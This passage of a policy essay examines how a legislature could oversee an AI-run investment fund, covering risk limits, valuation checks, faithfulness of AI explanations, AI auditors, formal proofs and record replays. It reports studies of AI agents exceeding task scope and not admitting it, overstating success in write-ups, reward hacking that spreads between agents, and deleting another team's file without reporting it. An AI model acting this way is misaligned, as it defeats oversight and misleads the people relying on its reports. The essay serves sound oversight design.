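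However, risk can also double without any borrowing. If the fund replaces its holdings with others that move twice as much, it still owns $1 trillion of assets and its leverage is still 1. The revised model again gives a VaR of $19.8 billion, when the real figure is $39.6 billion. To limit these riskier holdings, the legislature would need separate ceilings on each kind of asset. Leverage also misses most of the risk from swaps, because they barely show up in total assets. Counting derivatives at face value would include them, but it is a crude measure because it counts hedges as added risk.

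It could also tie the VaR limit to the model, as JPMorgan could have done in 2012. If a revision halves reported VaR, the limit drops from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the fund can keep its positions but not double them. Someone outside the fund has to keep the old model and run it beside the new one. That is easy with an ordinary program, but if the risk model is a large AI model on a supplier's computers, the overseers can't tell from the output which version produced it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports progress on cryptographic proofs that would let a supplier commit to one model and then prove that each response came from it. Such a proof would expose a secret change of model, but would not show that the original was any good.

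### Limits that take effect by themselves

JPMorgan's traders and Credit Suisse's client Archegos stayed over their limits for months because someone who wanted the profit could delay enforcing them. A legislature could remove that choice by requiring the custodian to refuse any purchase that would break a limit.

Automatic sales are more dangerous than automatic blocks on purchases. Suppose a fund has $1.2 trillion of assets and $200 billion of debt, which puts it at the leverage cap of 1.2. After a 30% fall, it would have $840 billion of assets and $640 billion of its own money, so its leverage would be 1.31. To get back to 1.2, it would have to sell $72 billion of assets into a falling market, and other investors would probably see the sales coming. It seems better to block purchases at once and leave decisions about sales to a standing body that must decide within a few days, since a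 legislature may not be sitting. Any increase in a limit should also become public immediately, so that staff can't raise it quietly, as bank staff did for Archegos.

### Prices from outside the fund

An outside valuer can price listed shares and bonds in a day, using the custodian's list and public prices. Unlisted assets are harder to value. The valuers whom Congress's oversight panel hired in 2008 could look up what investors were paying for similar securities from the same banks, but a private loan or a power station may have no comparable market price. The valuer might then rely on the fund's own model, so the valuation would not be an independent check.

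Some of the banks that did better in 2007 sold a small part of a holding to find out what buyers would pay. A legislature could require an AI-run fund to do the same. Suppose the fund reports $200 billion of unlisted assets, and each quarter the overseers pick $1 billion of them at random for sale. If buyers pay 15% less than the reported value, the whole group may be overstated by up to $30 billion, though part of the gap will be the cost of selling in a hurry. The overseers have to choose the assets, because a manager would naturally offer those with the most reliable prices.

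Alarms on unexplained losses also need honest daily prices, but using them takes very little expertise. If a day's loss is much larger than the fund's risk report implies, the custodian can block purchases until someone finds the cause.

The overseers can test the revised risk model by counting the days on which losses exceed VaR. Over 60 trading days, a correct model at 95% should produce about three such days. If the real standard deviation is twice the model's, there will be about twelve. If returns follow a bell curve, an alarm set at eight would catch the bad model about 94% of the time and go off for a correct one about 1% of the time. But the test takes three months, and the fund may already hold the doubled portfolio during that time. If markets stay quiet, the alarm won't go off until they turn. An asset that the fund carries at a constant value never triggers it, as happened with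 Citigroup's super-senior tranches.

### What an AI's explanation is worth

When an alarm goes off, overseers would naturally ask the AI why. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what actually produced the answer. It adds that measuring faithfulness is still an unsolved problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions.

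One sensible test is whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked for reasons. Other AI models then predicted the answer to a slightly different question, with and without having read the reasons. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the reasons delivered:

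Gain = (accuracy with reasons − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 80%, the gain is 20%, because a fifth of the errors are gone. The 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%, so their explanations were informative. But in 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one of these, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

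The best models misled all the readers about 7% of the time. At that rate, the explanations for 70 of every 1,000 trades would mislead overseers, who could not tell from the wording which 70 they were. The questions in the study were also much simpler than those involved in building a portfolio.

Models are even less reliable when asked whether they broke a rule. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on hacking tasks with a defined scope. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried to go outside that scope. When asked about it afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning they wrote while working often didn't mention it either. AISI caught the attempts by having another AI model read the full record of actions, and people also checked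 transcripts.

The closest parallel to a fund manager's annual report comes from the research group Epoch AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two leading models each got 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips to invent a better training method. Neither came close to a recent human result, yet both implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. The models had repeated almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. One model mentioned the repeats only in passing and the other left them out. Little in either write-up was strictly false, but people had to check every result.

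Luck can also make a worthless investment strategy look good. If luck moves a strategy's yearly result by a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best of 20 worthless strategies will appear to beat the market by about 3.7 points on average. That result would impress an overseer unless they also saw a log of all 20 trials.

AI agents cheat far more often on some models than on others. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and describes an agent that freed up storage space by deleting a file another team was using and then filed no report. A legislature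 can reduce this risk a lot by choosing the right model. Rates in a test may not carry over to a fund, but if they did, even a rate of 0.8% would mean 80 incidents a day in a fund whose agents carry out 10,000 tasks a day.

### AI systems as auditors

If people can't audit the fund, the legislature will be tempted to have other AI systems do it. Suppose each of two AI auditors misses 10% of serious errors. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same error 1% of the time. If the second auditor misses 60% of the errors the first one missed, perhaps because both were trained on similar data, both will miss the same error 6% of the time. Correlated failures also ruined the AAA tranches, and here too nobody can estimate the overlap well in advance.

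Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw a cheat that had passed, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. These agents were doing tasks, not auditing, so the result doesn't show that auditors would be corrupted. It does suggest keeping the auditors' systems separate from the manager's and removing rejected work from any record that other agents use.

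There is little evidence on whether a weaker reviewer can judge a stronger system. Mayne and colleagues found that fairly small models made better predictions after reading larger models' explanations, which is encouraging. They also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. An outside AI may therefore be a poor substitute for the manager's own account, even though that account is flawed. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer of AI-written papers "cannot be trusted in isolation". Reviewers who could also inspect the files behind the papers found three kinds of failure.

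People can still judge AI work when they know the subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents did all the engineering for two research projects, and scientists who had worked on the same questions rejected both resulting papers. Few legislators will know a $1 trillion portfolio that well. AISI also warns that its methods for catching cheating may work less well as models improve. An AI auditor looks useful for searching millions of records for rule violations, but much less useful for certifying that a strategy is safe.

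### Checking a rule and judging a forecast

Some checks don't require understanding the work being checked. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how its model Claude wrote a 13-million-line proof of the theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. At 50 lines a page and 30 pages an hour, reading it would take a person more than four years of full-time work. The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to read the proof. A reader only needs to trust the checker and understand the theorem's statement, which is one sentence long.

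The method also works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company's partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 widely used code libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees cover only specified entry points, inputs below 64 megabytes and a model of the computer rather than a real one.

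A leverage cap is much simpler to check. A short program can add up the custodian's list of positions, divide the total by the fund's own money and confirm that the result is below 1.2. This works no matter how clever the AI that chose the positions is. But the program can only check the rule that someone wrote. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part becomes stating what the proof should establish. If the law defines leverage as borrowed money, the program will correctly pass a fund with $1 trillion of swaps and no loans.

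No program can confirm that the fund's standard deviation will be 0.6%, because that is a claim about the future. Counting past losses helps overseers judge the risk on ordinary days but hardly helps them judge the risk of disaster. Suppose one strategy has a 1% chance each year of losing half the fund and another has a 5% chance. The first has about a 90% chance of avoiding such a loss for ten years, and the second about 60%, so overseers can't tell from a decade of good results which strategy they have. They can only decide how large a loss the public could bear and cap the positions accordingly.

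### Records, replays and outside investigators

Human managers were opaque too. Bruno Iksil and his former bosses at JPMorgan still disagree about who was responsible for the London Whale trades. But an AI's operators can save every input, draft and trade. The misleading write-ups in Epoch AI's study came to light through saved transcripts, which showed that the models knew the repeated runs would inflate their scores.

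Investigators can also rerun an AI's decision with one condition changed, which was impossible with the decisions people made at JPMorgan in January 2012. In the $20 billion example, they could give the AI the same market data 100 times with the original limit and 100 times with a limit of $40 billion. If it revises the risk model 80 times with the original limit and 15 times with the higher one, the original limit probably caused most of the revisions, even if the AI gives a different reason.

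Overseers can put a model's stated reason to a similar test. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models choose between candidates and say what a rejected one lacked, such as a director's date of death. He then asked again with the missing fact added, and separately with an irrelevant sentence added. In one group of three models, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice outnumbered cases where only the irrelevant sentence did by about 3.6 to 1. A second group showed no clear effect. In about a third of the specific complaints, the fact the model called missing was already there. The method requires few resources and no expert judge, but its results so far are mixed.

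To replay an AI's decision reliably, the fund would have to keep the exact model, its settings and all its inputs, and an independent body should hold the copy. When Rastogi set models to pick the most likely next word and repeated 1,264 unchanged questions, they made the same choice every time. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that under other settings, the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input. A perfect replay would still show only what the AI would do, not whether its decision was sound.

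An inquiry into an incident at OpenAI in July 2026 gives an idea of the cost. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at the company and used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. That is under 4% of what Congress's oversight panel spent, though the three investigators looked mostly at a single week. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice. The second time, it gave them a fuller set of transcripts because they had pointed out that the earlier data was incomplete. A legislature shouldn't depend on such goodwill, so it should secure a right of access to complete records in the contract before the fund starts trading. Congress failed to do this when it gave money to banks.

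### Experts and people who can be liable

Expert members could still do useful work, such as defining leverage properly, choosing disaster scenarios and spotting a weak valuation, but they could not vouch for the AI's choices. At METR, an organization that tests advanced models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it has become harder to measure what new models can do. One or two experts on a committee will not do better alone than these professional evaluators.

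Personal liability wouldn't work on the AI, which has no money or career to lose. Making an official pay for the AI's bad trades would be little better, because competent people would refuse the job. The law could instead make named officials liable for duties a person can carry out, such as keeping the old risk model running, storing the records and reporting a breach within a day. A judge could then decide a case by asking whether the officials had followed the rules, much as the court did with Silicon Valley Bank's officers.

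| Control | Does it carry over? | What it needs, or why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage cap | Yes | A custodian's list of positions, with derivatives at face value and separate ceilings for risky assets |
| Limits with automatic consequences | Yes | A custodian that can refuse purchases, and a limit that tightens when a new model lowers reported risk |
| Alarms on unexplained profit or loss | In part | Daily market prices, so they miss problems in unlisted assets |
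| Independent valuation | In part | Public prices, or test sales that the overseers choose |
| Outside investigators | In part | Complete records, a stored copy of the AI and a legal right to both |
| AI auditors | In part | Separation from the manager; they can look for broken rules but can't certify a strategy |
| Expert members | In part | A job limited to setting rules and tests |
| Personal liability | In part | Named people with duties they can perform |
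| Questioning the manager afterwards | No | The AI's account may be untrue, so investigators have to test it against records and replays |
| Scrutiny by lenders | No | A fund that borrows little has few lenders |
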